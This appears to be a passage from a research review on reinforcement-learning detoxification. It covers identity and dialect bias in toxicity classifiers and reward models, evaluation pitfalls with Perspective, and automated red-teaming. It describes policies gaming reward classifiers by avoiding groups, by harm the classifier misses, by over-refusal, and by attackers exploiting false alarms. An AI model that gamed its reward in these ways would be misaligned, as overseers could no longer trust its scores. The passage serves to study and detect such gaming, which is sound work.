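General reward models may add to this preference. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on prompts and replies translated into AAE by automatic rules. When the prompt was in AAE, every model scored the standard English reply higher on average than its AAE version. But AAE speakers had rated the output of some rules as only moderately natural, so part of the penalty may be for awkward writing. On pairs of human-written texts without prompts, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE significantly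 higher, and two showed no significant difference.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found no uniform penalty, since every reward model it tested preferred different dialects on different topics. Training against such a reward wouldn't necessarily push a policy away from AAE in general. Toxicity classifiers have a more consistent bias, so these results can't show what a toxicity reward would do.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tested whether models could guess the intended answer from transcripts of a word game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Before fine-tuning, a Mistral model was right about 8% of the time for each group. After supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. The model understood all three groups better, but the gap between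 them grew. The experiment did not test the effects of toxicity training.

Reward models can also have trouble understanding AAE. Mire and colleagues found that they were 4 percentage points less accurate on average at picking the better of two replies when the text was in AAE. In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply that disclosed the PIN when the text was in standard English, but scored the disclosure higher when the prompt and replies were in AAE. A policy trained on such scores could become less safe for AAE speakers and less likely to write like them.

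Reinforcement learning also doesn't reliably remove prejudice that a model already has. *Aligning to What?* (2025) tested covert bias by comparing a model's attitudes towards speakers of African American English and standard American English. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had no meaningful effect on this bias with any of the training methods, datasets or base models tested.

### Is the lost coverage an acceptable price?

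Xu and colleagues argue that detoxification harms the groups it is supposed to protect. If a model handles African American English badly, its speakers have to switch to another dialect to get good service, which is tiring and demeaning and may discourage them from using the model. If a model avoids discussing an identity, people with that identity may feel silenced, and others may conclude that the subject is shameful. Their example is Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

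It is less clear how much harm a change of dialect does. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that wrote in AAE less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. They and Kou and colleagues think AAE speakers should have a say in whether models write in the dialect. Speakers who don't want a model to imitate their dialect may still reasonably expect it to understand them.

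A developer could reply that some loss of coverage is acceptable if the model produces less abuse. Abuse is often aimed at the same minorities, so they benefit too. In Welbl and colleagues' test with 100 texts per condition, the strictest filter lowered average human-rated toxicity from 0.11 to 0.02 after AAE prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 after White-aligned ones. Some of the lost language may also be inappropriate for a machine. Welbl and colleagues consider it unsafe for a language model to use reclaimed slurs, even though members of the group can use them safely, because the model has no identity of its own. They accept that some applications call for a different rule.

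This reply is strongest when a model still produces a lot of abuse, and it weakens as training goes on. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those that scored above 0.5 after the strictest filter. Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models to be harmless. Lowering the score further at that point would mainly remove harmless text, much of it about gay people, and would prevent little abuse. Welbl and colleagues don't think the trade-off is unavoidable, particularly if future classifiers are less biased.

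## Does removing identity bias from the reward solve the problem?

If a classifier's false alarms teach a policy to avoid certain groups, an obvious remedy is to correct the classifier before training. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried this in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*. Their reinforcement learning method, Reinforce-Detoxify, greatly lowered GPT-2's toxicity scores on prompts about every group they tested, but they did not measure whether the trained model still wrote about those groups.

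### The Reinforce-Detoxify experiment

The reward classifier is a version of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters that turns a text into a numerical representation. Faal and colleagues trained it on six tasks that share this representation, a technique known as multi-task learning. The first task is predicting whether a comment is toxic, and the second is predicting the type of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult. The other four are predicting which genders, religions, ethnicities and sexual orientations the comment mentions. Only the toxicity prediction counts towards the reward.

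The method trains the classifier to recognise a mention of Islam as a reference to an identity, which is meant to make it less likely to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. The method does not guarantee this, because learning to detect identity terms also makes them easier to use as evidence of toxicity.

Faal and colleagues compared their classifier with one trained on the toxicity task alone. Their classifier had higher precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic (0.89 versus 0.83), and higher recall, the share of toxic comments that are flagged (0.90 versus 0.71). They did not break these figures down by group, so the gain could come entirely from comments that mention no group. The second task could also explain the gain, since learning to spot threats and insults is similar to learning to spot toxicity.

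Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, give some reason to doubt that the identity tasks helped. On the same collection of comments, they found that learning to detect identity mentions did not improve toxicity detection (F1 was 0.63 with the extra task and 0.64 without it). They had more success doing the opposite, adjusting the shared representation to make it worse at predicting which group a comment mentions. This left F1 at 0.63 or 0.64 and helped the classifier generalise to groups absent from its training data.

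A policy can't raise its reward by switching from one religion to another if the classifier can't distinguish between them. However, Schäfer and colleagues deliberately kept the classifier's information about whether a comment mentions any group, because it helps to detect abuse. A policy could therefore still get a higher reward by not mentioning any group.

For reinforcement learning, Faal and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with PPO on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They calculated the advantage as the reward for a sampled continuation minus the reward for the one the policy produces when it always picks the most likely token, so they didn't need to train a value model. They adjusted beta during training to keep the KL divergence from the original model near 18 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

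A policy could avoid mentioning a group and stay well within that target. If GPT-2 mentioned the group in 10% of its continuations, a policy that never produced those continuations, but kept the relative probabilities of the rest, would have a KL divergence from GPT-2 of −ln(0.9), or about 0.1 nats. The penalty did keep the policy's continuations fluent; without it, they broke down into a repeated phrase or word fragment.

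The researchers compared their model, Reinforce-Detoxify, with the original GPT-2 and with versions detoxified by three other methods. One was PPLM, which Xu and colleagues had also tested. DAPT continues training on non-toxic text, and DExperts raises the probability of tokens that are likely under a model of non-toxic text and unlikely under a model of toxic text. On 2,000 toxic prompts, with 20 continuations each, Reinforce-Detoxify lowered the expected maximum toxicity from GPT-2's 0.64 to 0.17, compared with 0.49 for DAPT, 0.61 for PPLM and 0.68 for DExperts. DExperts did worse than the untreated model, which suggests that the baselines were not performing as well as they could.

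Faal and colleagues tested results for individual groups using BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different genders, ethnicities and religions. The table shows toxicity probability (in per cent) and perplexity.

| Prompts about | Toxicity, GPT-2 | Toxicity, DAPT | Toxicity, Reinforce-Detoxify | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Reinforce-Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
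| Women | 52.5 | 29.8 | 2.2 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7 | 24.8 | 1.8 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5 | 20.9 | 3.4 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0 | 28.0 | 2.0 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 45.3 | 30.4 | 2.0 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

The gap of seven percentage points between African and European Americans disappeared. The rates for Asian and European Americans, which had matched, both became very low, but the rate for Asian Americans ended up almost twice as high.

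These results can't show that correcting the classifier helped, because Faal and colleagues never trained a policy with the toxicity-only classifier as the reward. Such a policy might have scored about the same.

They also don't show how often the trained model discusses the groups. The paper names coverage of minority topics as a goal, but it measures only toxicity and perplexity. Each BOLD prompt already introduces the subject, and a continuation that leaves that subject gets a low toxicity score just as a respectful one does. The paper's examples include both kinds. The trained model continued an opening about two Asian girls talking with text about a film studio and its "key players", and it continued an opening about a Black woman with a remark about her large family.

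Perplexity rose by a third on prompts about religion, which is the only clear sign of a problem in the table. The paper says Reinforce-Detoxify has lower perplexity than DAPT for all identities, but by the paper's figures it is higher for religion (95.1 against 77.3) and slightly higher for men. On four of the other groups, perplexity fell below GPT-2's. This could mean the text became more fluent, but vague, predictable text also has low perplexity.

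### Measuring a classifier's bias

Faal and colleagues trained their classifier on data that would have let them test it separately for each identity group. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released this dataset, now usually called Civil Comments, with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). It contains 1.8 million online comments with toxicity labels. For about 450,000 of them, crowdworkers also marked which identities the comment refers to. The human labels include references that a word list would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god".

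Borkan and colleagues proposed several metrics based on AUC. Each compares a different set of toxic comments with a different set of harmless ones, and "background" means comments that don't mention the group in question:

- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and toxic comments that both mention the group.
- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic background comments. A low value points to false alarms.
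- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless background comments. A low value points to missed harm.

Here is a small example with invented toxicity scores, before and after a developer corrects the classifier.

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Group mentioned, before correction | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.90 |
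| Group mentioned, after correction | 0.25, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.90 |

Before the correction, the subgroup AUC is 1 because both harmless comments about the group score below both toxic ones. The BPSN AUC is 0.75 because one of its four pairs is in the wrong order, with a harmless comment about the group scoring 0.70 and a toxic background comment scoring 0.60. After the correction, all three metrics equal 1.

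After debiasing, a moderator can use a threshold of 0.5 to separate harmless from toxic comments, whether or not they mention the group. But harmless comments that mention the group still score 0.30 on average, compared with 0.15 for those that don't. If the reward is 1 minus the score and beta is 0.05, this gap of 0.15 divides the odds of mentioning the group by exp(3), or about 20.

Borkan and colleagues define another metric, the negative average equality gap (negative AEG), that detects such shifts. It is 0.5 minus the probability that a random harmless background comment scores higher than a random harmless comment about the group. It is 0 if neither tends to score higher and 0.5 if the comment about the group always does. In the example, it is 0.5 before and after the correction.

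Something similar happened with Perspective. Borkan and colleagues used simple template sentences to compare its original toxicity model with a later one that Jigsaw had debiased by adding harmless training examples, as Dixon and colleagues had proposed.

| Term | BPSN AUC, original | BPSN AUC, debiased | Negative AEG, original | Negative AEG, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
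| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

After debiasing, the model was far less likely to give harmless sentences containing "gay" higher toxicity scores than toxic background sentences. It still scored them higher than harmless background sentences about 97% of the time. This upward shift became more consistent for "queer" and "black", although the bias lessened for some other terms, such as "trans". Among real comments, debiasing helped mainly with short ones.

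The choice of metric can change which classifier looks best. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) prefers BPSN AUC to subgroup AUC because BPSN AUC targets false alarms on text that mentions identities. But in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021), the methods with the least bias by both metrics were not the best by negative AEG. Negative AEG is more relevant to a reward classifier, though it measures only how often one score exceeds another, not by how much.

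### Equal averages can hide a difference

Even a classifier that gives harmless sentences the same average score whether or not they mention a group can distort what a policy writes about that group. Suppose that harmless sentences that don't mention Muslims all score 0.15. Of those that do, half describe a festival and score 0.01, and half describe discrimination and score 0.29. Their average is also 0.15, and the negative AEG is 0.

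With a beta of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a festival sentence relative to a discrimination sentence by exp(5.6), or about 270. Sentences about discrimination fall from half of the harmless sentences about Muslims to 0.4%. The odds of mentioning Muslims at all still rise about eightfold, because festival sentences increase by far more than the others decrease. A researcher who counted only mentions would see more discussion of Muslims and miss that discrimination had almost disappeared from it.

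Borkan and colleagues simulated a comparable case, in which a group's scores have the same mean as the background's but spread more widely. None of their metrics detected the difference. They say that whether it is a problem depends on how the classifier is used. It probably is a problem for a reward, because the policy can learn to produce the sentences that score best, whereas a moderation tool scores whatever comments people post.

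A more direct check is to score pairs of harmless sentences that differ only in the group or topic they mention, then divide the gap in reward by beta. This gives the change in log odds that training would produce at the optimum.

### Audits of general reward models

Developers now often use reward models trained on human preferences, alone or alongside a safety classifier. Two audits from 2025 tested such models for identity and dialect bias. Neither audit trained a policy, so the results show what the models reward but not what a policy would learn from those rewards.

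In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 or 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They listed the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for two models from the same developer. One model scored "LOVE" highest and put "blacks" near the bottom, among terms for violent crimes. The other scored "freedom" highest and put "homosexuals" below "jihadists" and most fragments of computer code.

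The researchers also compared the reward models' rankings with the votes of 12,515 website users on pairs of things, people and concepts. The users' votes placed "Black people" about 203rd of some 7,500 items, while the reward models placed it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that identity terms are overrepresented among the rejected or unsafe answers in the models' training data.

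An ethnic group is an odd answer to such odd questions, so a reward model could reasonably give it a low score and still score an ordinary sentence about the group fairly. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures with each item. The audit is better evidence that identity terms affect scores than of how much they would affect the score of a realistic reply. The ten models' rankings also differed considerably (the average rank correlation between two models was 0.55), so a policy's treatment of a group could depend on which reward model its developer chose.

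Mire and colleagues audited reward models on AAE with more realistic material, using 1,843 prompts from a standard reward model test, each with a better and a worse reply. Accuracy fell on the AAE versions by a statistically significant amount for 12 of the 17 models, and the drop reached 7 percentage points for two. Some of the errors would encourage over-refusal. When the prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down, one model scored a sympathetic reply that recommended a vet higher than a refusal if the replies were in standard English, but scored the refusal higher if they were in AAE.

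The reward models preferred standard English replies whether the prompt was in African American English (AAE) or standard English, so a policy would get a higher reward for matching the user's dialect only when the user wrote standard English. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the data used to train reward models, which may partly explain why the models were less accurate on AAE.

### Guard models in 2026

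Guard models had more varied training than the early toxicity classifiers, but they still treat groups differently. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guard models, each with about eight billion parameters, on web sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. The table shows the percentage of sentences each guard flagged. For Qwen3Guard, this percentage includes sentences labelled "controversial", which earn no reward in the Qwen team's guard-only set-up.

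| Guard model | Cisgender people mentioned | Transgender people mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 |

The rates are high because the comparison includes only sentences already flagged by at least one of four older filters of the kind developers use to clean training data. They are not false alarm rates, since the sentences about transgender people may have contained more harmful or sexual material. Content may also explain why Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. A simple list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, so many of them may have come from pornographic pages.

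Two annotators also judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the content that a guard had flagged. This suggests that many of the flags were mistaken, or at least stricter than these annotators would like. But both annotators were linguistics students, and the researchers had oversampled sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed, so the figure is not an error rate for guards in general. This audit also tested classifiers without training a policy.

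If a policy wrote sentences like these and Qwen3Guard gave each one a reward of 0 or 1, the formula for the optimum implies a limit on the damage. With a small beta, only sentences that pass would remain, in their original proportions. About 32% of the sentences about transgender people pass, compared with 56% of those about cisgender people, so the odds of mentioning transgender rather than cisgender people would fall by a little under half. A graded score has no such limit, because the reward also varies among sentences that pass.

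General language models used as judges can make the same kind of mistake. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a person who says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged this statement, while Gemma 2 9B correctly did not.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested how dialect affects the safety filters that image generators apply to users' prompts. It compared prompts translated into various dialects with prompts that contained a similar amount of random typos. The typos barely changed the filters' performance, but dialect grammar often changed it substantially, so making a classifier robust to typos would probably not remove its dialect bias. Indian English had almost no effect, so the filters don't react to everything non-standard, and a good result for one dialect doesn't guarantee a good result for another.

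## How can one tell gaming from a real fall in toxicity?

Training against a toxicity classifier nearly always improves that classifier's scores, whether the policy becomes less toxic or learns to game the classifier. To tell which has happened, researchers need a measurement that training didn't optimise, and several detoxification papers don't include one.

### Training and testing on the same classifier

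Four reinforcement learning studies from 2023 and 2024 tested their models on RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective. In two of them, Perspective had also supplied the reward.

| Study | Year | Reward classifier | Test classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2023 | Perspective | Perspective |
| Cao and colleagues | 2024 | Perspective | Perspective |
| Scalena and colleagues | 2023 | A hate-speech detector built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT | Perspective |
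| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Their own, trained on comments from a public competition | Perspective |

The first two studies included human evaluations only of other tasks (question answering and summarisation), while Li and colleagues had people judge the detoxified texts.

In addition to the Perspective reward, Cao and colleagues' method has GPT-3.5 mark the toxic passages in each output. A policy trained on these marks alone got better Perspective scores than one trained on the Perspective reward alone. This result is harder to dismiss as circular because gaming Perspective is an unlikely explanation, although the method allows GPT-3.5 to see Perspective's score before it marks the text.

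Training on the test classifier may also explain part of a gap between two papers' results for PPO. Cao and colleagues report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.218 and a toxicity probability of 4.4% with Perspective as the reward. Li and colleagues report 0.288 and 13.0% with a different reward. Both papers started from GPT-2 large, but their training details differed and Perspective may have changed in between, so this is only a hint.

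The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. It describes a loop in which researchers label data with Perspective, train models on the labels, then grade the models with Perspective again. A model that has inherited Perspective's errors does well in such a test because the test contains the same errors.

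### When does a second classifier help?

A second classifier can expose gaming only if its errors differ from the first one's. In the earlier invented example, harm that the first classifier misses gets a reward of 0.95 and makes up nearly all the harm left after training.

Now consider two possible test classifiers, each of which detects about 80% of the harm before training. One has independent errors: it detects 80% of every kind of harm. The other shares the reward classifier's weaknesses, detecting 85% of the harm that the reward classifier catches but only 10% of the harm it misses. Leaving false alarms aside, they would report the following:

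| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 64% | 20% |
| Reward classifier | 60% | 0.04% |
| Test classifier with independent errors | 51% | 16% |
| Test classifier with shared errors | 51% | 2% |

The classifier with independent errors underestimates the harm both times but correctly shows a fall of about two-thirds. The classifier with shared errors makes harm appear to have almost disappeared. An accuracy test on the original model's outputs would hardly distinguish the two.

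Classifiers trained on the same comments, or on labels from similar people, are likely to share errors. Li and colleagues used competition data from Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective, so their reward and test classifiers may be less independent than they look. The reward and test can also share a technical limit. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. If a policy learned to put abuse after that point, Perspective would not detect it, whether used as the reward or the test. The early studies' outputs of 20 to 48 tokens were too short for this to matter, but many chat responses are longer than 501 characters.

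A high correlation between two classifiers is therefore weak evidence against gaming. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) takes it as a sign that a model hadn't overfitted to its reward classifier, but shared errors also raise the correlation. The paper's comparison with GPT-4's judgments is a better test, because GPT-4 is a very different kind of model.

A second classifier can reveal gaming if it differs enough from the one used as the reward. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trained an attacker model to write prompts that draw toxic replies from another model, with a RoBERTa hate-speech detector as the reward. The detector gave the attacker's prompts high scores, but a check with Llama Guard showed that they didn't draw toxic replies from Llama 2.

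The second classifier must also be good at detecting toxicity. *RL-IF* (2026) trained GPT-Neo, an English-language model, with PPO and tested it with a separate classifier specifically to guard against reward hacking. That classifier comes from DaNLP, a toolkit for Danish, so although its errors surely differ from those of the English reward classifier, it may also miss a lot of English abuse.

*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) used the same Danish classifier, then checked the results with the reward classifier and two English classifiers. It compared standard PPO with methods that select which data to learn from at each update. Every method that selected data to raise expected reward produced far less toxic text than standard PPO, according to all four classifiers. The size of the advantage is less certain, since for one method it was about fourfold by the Danish classifier and about tenfold by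 the two English ones. The agreement between the English classifiers adds little evidence, because both were trained on Jigsaw's comments.

### What human raters found

The most detailed human evidence comes from Welbl and colleagues, who detoxified a language model without reinforcement learning. They filtered its training data with Perspective, and also tried PPLM and an output filter that samples up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that a BERT classifier scores below 0.01. Combining the strictest data filter with the output filter cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01. The researchers doubted that improving on such low scores would mean anything, so they turned to human raters.

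The researchers prepared 300 continuations for each version of the model. Random sampling would have produced very few with high scores, so they drew 35% from each of the two lower quarters of Perspective's score range and 15% from each of the two upper quarters. At least three people from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added to any toxicity in the prompt. The researchers counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, dropped the "not sure" answers (about 1%), and weighted the averages to correct for the oversampling.

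Human-rated toxicity fell largely in step with the average Perspective score, and it also fell after data filtering in the smaller test with tweets as prompts. Perspective was used both to filter the data and to score the models, so an improvement can be real even when the test is circular.

The high scores that remained were much less reliable. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, raters judged most of these continuations non-toxic. On toxic prompts, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings in this range was 0.65 for the original model but 0.13 after the strictest data filter. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 45 continuations per model in this range, counting toxic and non-toxic prompts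 together. With all three methods combined, the researchers could find only three continuations that scored this high.

In a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations containing the word "gay" and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. People often disagree about such cases. Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters had no clear instructions on whether to count sarcasm, neutral reports of crimes or quotations of abuse as toxic.

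Human ratings can also share a classifier's errors. Welbl and colleagues adapted the instructions that Perspective's annotators use, so their raters, like Perspective's, judged manners. They acknowledge that they didn't draw raters' attention to dialect, although doing so had made a clear difference in Sap and colleagues' experiment.

It is risky to assume that human ratings would improve as much after reinforcement learning. An output filter that samples at most four continuations can make any text at most four times as common, but the optimal policy with a beta of 0.1 can make one about 22,000 times as common. Rare harm that the classifier misses could therefore become much more common than it would with filtering. The sample of rated continuations was also better suited to finding false alarms than missed harm, because only 105 of the 300 came from the lowest quarter of the score range,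 which contains nearly all the output of a strongly detoxified model. Even if raters had found nothing toxic among 105 random texts, the true rate could be almost 3%.

### Why the remaining alarms are mostly false

The false alarms follow from simple arithmetic. If p is the share of outputs that are toxic, s the share of toxic outputs that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags, then

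share of flagged outputs that are toxic = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that the classifier flags 80% of toxic outputs and 2% of harmless ones, and that detoxification changes only p.

| Toxic outputs | Correctly flagged | False alarms | All flagged | Share of flagged outputs that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 82% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 4% |

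The classifier is no worse in the last row than in the first. The last row has much less toxic text to detect and slightly more harmless text that the classifier can flag by mistake. Toxicity falls a hundredfold, but the flagged share falls less than fivefold and can't go much below 2%. To lower the flagged share further, a policy has to avoid harmless text that the classifier would flag.

The share of texts that are toxic also affects how to read a single score. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of toxicity for texts from a set like that one. If only 1% of a model's outputs are toxic and the classifier otherwise behaves as it did on that set, the odds that an output scoring 0.9 is toxic are 9 × 1/99, a probability of about 8%.

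These calculations assume that s and f stay fixed, but reinforcement learning can change them. A policy that games the classifier shifts towards harmful outputs that the classifier misses. This lowers s, which makes the flagged outputs an even worse measure of how much harm there is.

### A classifier that changes, and then closes

Comparing toxicity scores over time requires a classifier that stays the same, and Perspective has changed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. The number of prompts counted as toxic had dropped to 11,676, from 21,744 in the scores published in 2020. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way. The texts were identical, so the difference came entirely from updates to Perspective.

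Updates also changed how models compared with one another. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark of language models that had been running for about six months. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a recently published detoxification method, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 when the same texts were rescored. The researchers found no announcement that would explain such a large change.

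A drop of that size is larger than many of the improvements that papers report. In Cao and colleagues' main comparison, their method scored 0.133 and PPO scored 0.218, a difference of 0.085. They copied the PPO figure from earlier work, so an update to Perspective could account for some of the gap. But they also trained Llama 2 with both methods and found a similar difference (0.176 against 0.276), which suggests that much of the improvement, as measured by Perspective, is real.

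An update to the classifier during a training run can make the reward jump although the policy hasn't changed. The update may also correct an error that the policy was exploiting, which is good for safety but makes the reward curve hard to interpret. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing model outputs with the date of scoring, and rescoring old outputs before comparing them with new ones. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) repeated its Perspective tests with an open-weight classifier, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. The methods compared the same way under both classifiers.

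Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026, after which researchers won't be able to use it to rescore text. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for new access or higher quotas after February 2026, and it won't help users move to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These will help researchers compare new classifiers with Perspective, but they don't cover the outputs of a newly trained policy. The alternatives to Perspective have drawbacks too. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name. With open guard models, the definition of harm depends on the written policy in the prompt, so researchers need to record that text along with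 the model version.

### Checks for each kind of gaming

No single check detects every kind of gaming, but a few fairly simple checks together detect most kinds if researchers run each one before and after training.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Held-out classifiers | Harm that the reward classifier misses |
| Human audit of outputs that pass | Harm that every available classifier misses |
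| Refusal rate | Over-refusal |
| Topic coverage | Avoidance of groups, dialects or subjects |
| Output diversity | Stock replies and mode collapse |

A held-out classifier should be trained on different data than the reward classifier, and its version should stay fixed. The clearest warning sign of gaming is a reward that keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or gets worse. Developers who use the held-out score to decide when to stop training are also optimising for it, if only weakly, so they need another classifier for the final test.

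For the human audit, researchers should sample at random from the outputs that the reward classifier passes, because flagged outputs can't contain missed harm. If raters find no harm in 300 such outputs, the true rate of harm among them is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). Multiplying this rate by the share of outputs that pass gives missed harm as a share of all outputs, which distinguishes escape from concentration. The work is unpleasant, and in Welbl and colleagues' survey, about 62% of annotators said it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

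Evaluators should report refusal rates separately for harmful and harmless prompts, since a combined rate can hide how many refusals were mistakes, as it did in the Qwen3Guard experiment. A policy can also evade a question without refusing it, so raters should judge whether replies stay on topic.

Researchers can measure topic coverage by comparing the number and content of harmless mentions of each group in the model's free-form text.

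Papers usually measure diversity as the share of word sequences in a text that are distinct. This share fell from 0.85 to 0.80 after PPO in Cao and colleagues' results, and barely changed in Wu and colleagues'. But a short stock refusal repeats no words, so it scores very well if the calculation treats each text separately. Pooling the replies to many different prompts before counting would reveal repetition between them. Diversity on harmless prompts is more informative, because a model may reasonably decline many harmful requests in similar words.

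## How do automated red-teaming attackers cheat the classifiers that score them?

Developers also use toxicity classifiers to train models that find harmful behavior in other models. In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and a classifier scores each answer for toxicity. Higher scores give the attacker a higher reward, so it learns to write prompts that draw toxic answers. The target normally stays fixed during this training. Its developers then use the successful prompts to find and fix its weaknesses.

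An attacker earns reward when the classifier scores the target's answer as toxic, so it can cheat by finding prompts that the target answers harmlessly but the classifier flags by mistake. It earns nothing for harm that the classifier misses, so training moves it away from prompts that produce dangerous answers that score as safe. This makes the attacker a poor check on a policy that developers detoxified with the same classifier. Such a policy can game its own reward with harm that the classifier misses, so that is the harm it is most likely to have kept.

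False alarms are a bigger problem when the target model is safe because, as with a detoxified policy, most flagged answers are harmless once real harm is rare. An untrained attacker's early reward can therefore come mostly from the classifier's mistakes if the target is well defended, whereas with a weak target it comes mostly from real harm. Training then reinforces whatever was rewarded at the start.

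### Collapse onto one question

Much of this set-up goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot based on another copy of Gopher. The classifier was a smaller Gopher model, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, and it read both the question and the reply. Perspective and other classifiers that ignored the earlier conversation were inaccurate on this task.

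The researchers first had Gopher write 500,000 questions without any training, simply by continuing a list of questions to ask someone. The classifier rated 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive. Fine-tuning the attacker on the successful questions raised this to 8.7%, and reinforcement learning started from there. If p is the classifier's probability that a reply is offensive, the reward was

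−log(1 − p)

and a text without a question mark earned −3. Unlike 1 minus a Perspective score, this reward has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when p is 0.5, 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, so the attacker gains a great deal by moving from replies that are probably offensive, by the classifier's estimate, to replies that almost certainly are.

A KL penalty kept the attacker close to its starting point. The training loss weighted the penalty by α and the reinforcement learning term by 1 − α, roughly equivalent to a beta of α/(1 − α). Perez and colleagues tried three values of α. They measured the variety of the attacker's questions by the share of distinct three-word sequences and by self-BLEU, which is higher when questions resemble one another.

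| Source of questions | Approximate beta | Replies rated offensive | Distinct three-word sequences | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 3.7% | 70.5% | 42.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | | 8.7% | 61.6% | 49.8 |
| RL, α = 0.4 | 0.67 | 13.9% | 60.5% | 51.8 |
| RL, α = 0.35 | 0.54 | 27.7% | 33.3% | 79.3 |
| RL, α = 0.3 | 0.43 | 42.3% | 23.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid human adversaries | | 11.7% | 69.1% | 48.5 |

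Lowering beta, the penalty weight, by about a third tripled the rate of offensive replies and removed most of the variety in the questions. At the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as variations on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

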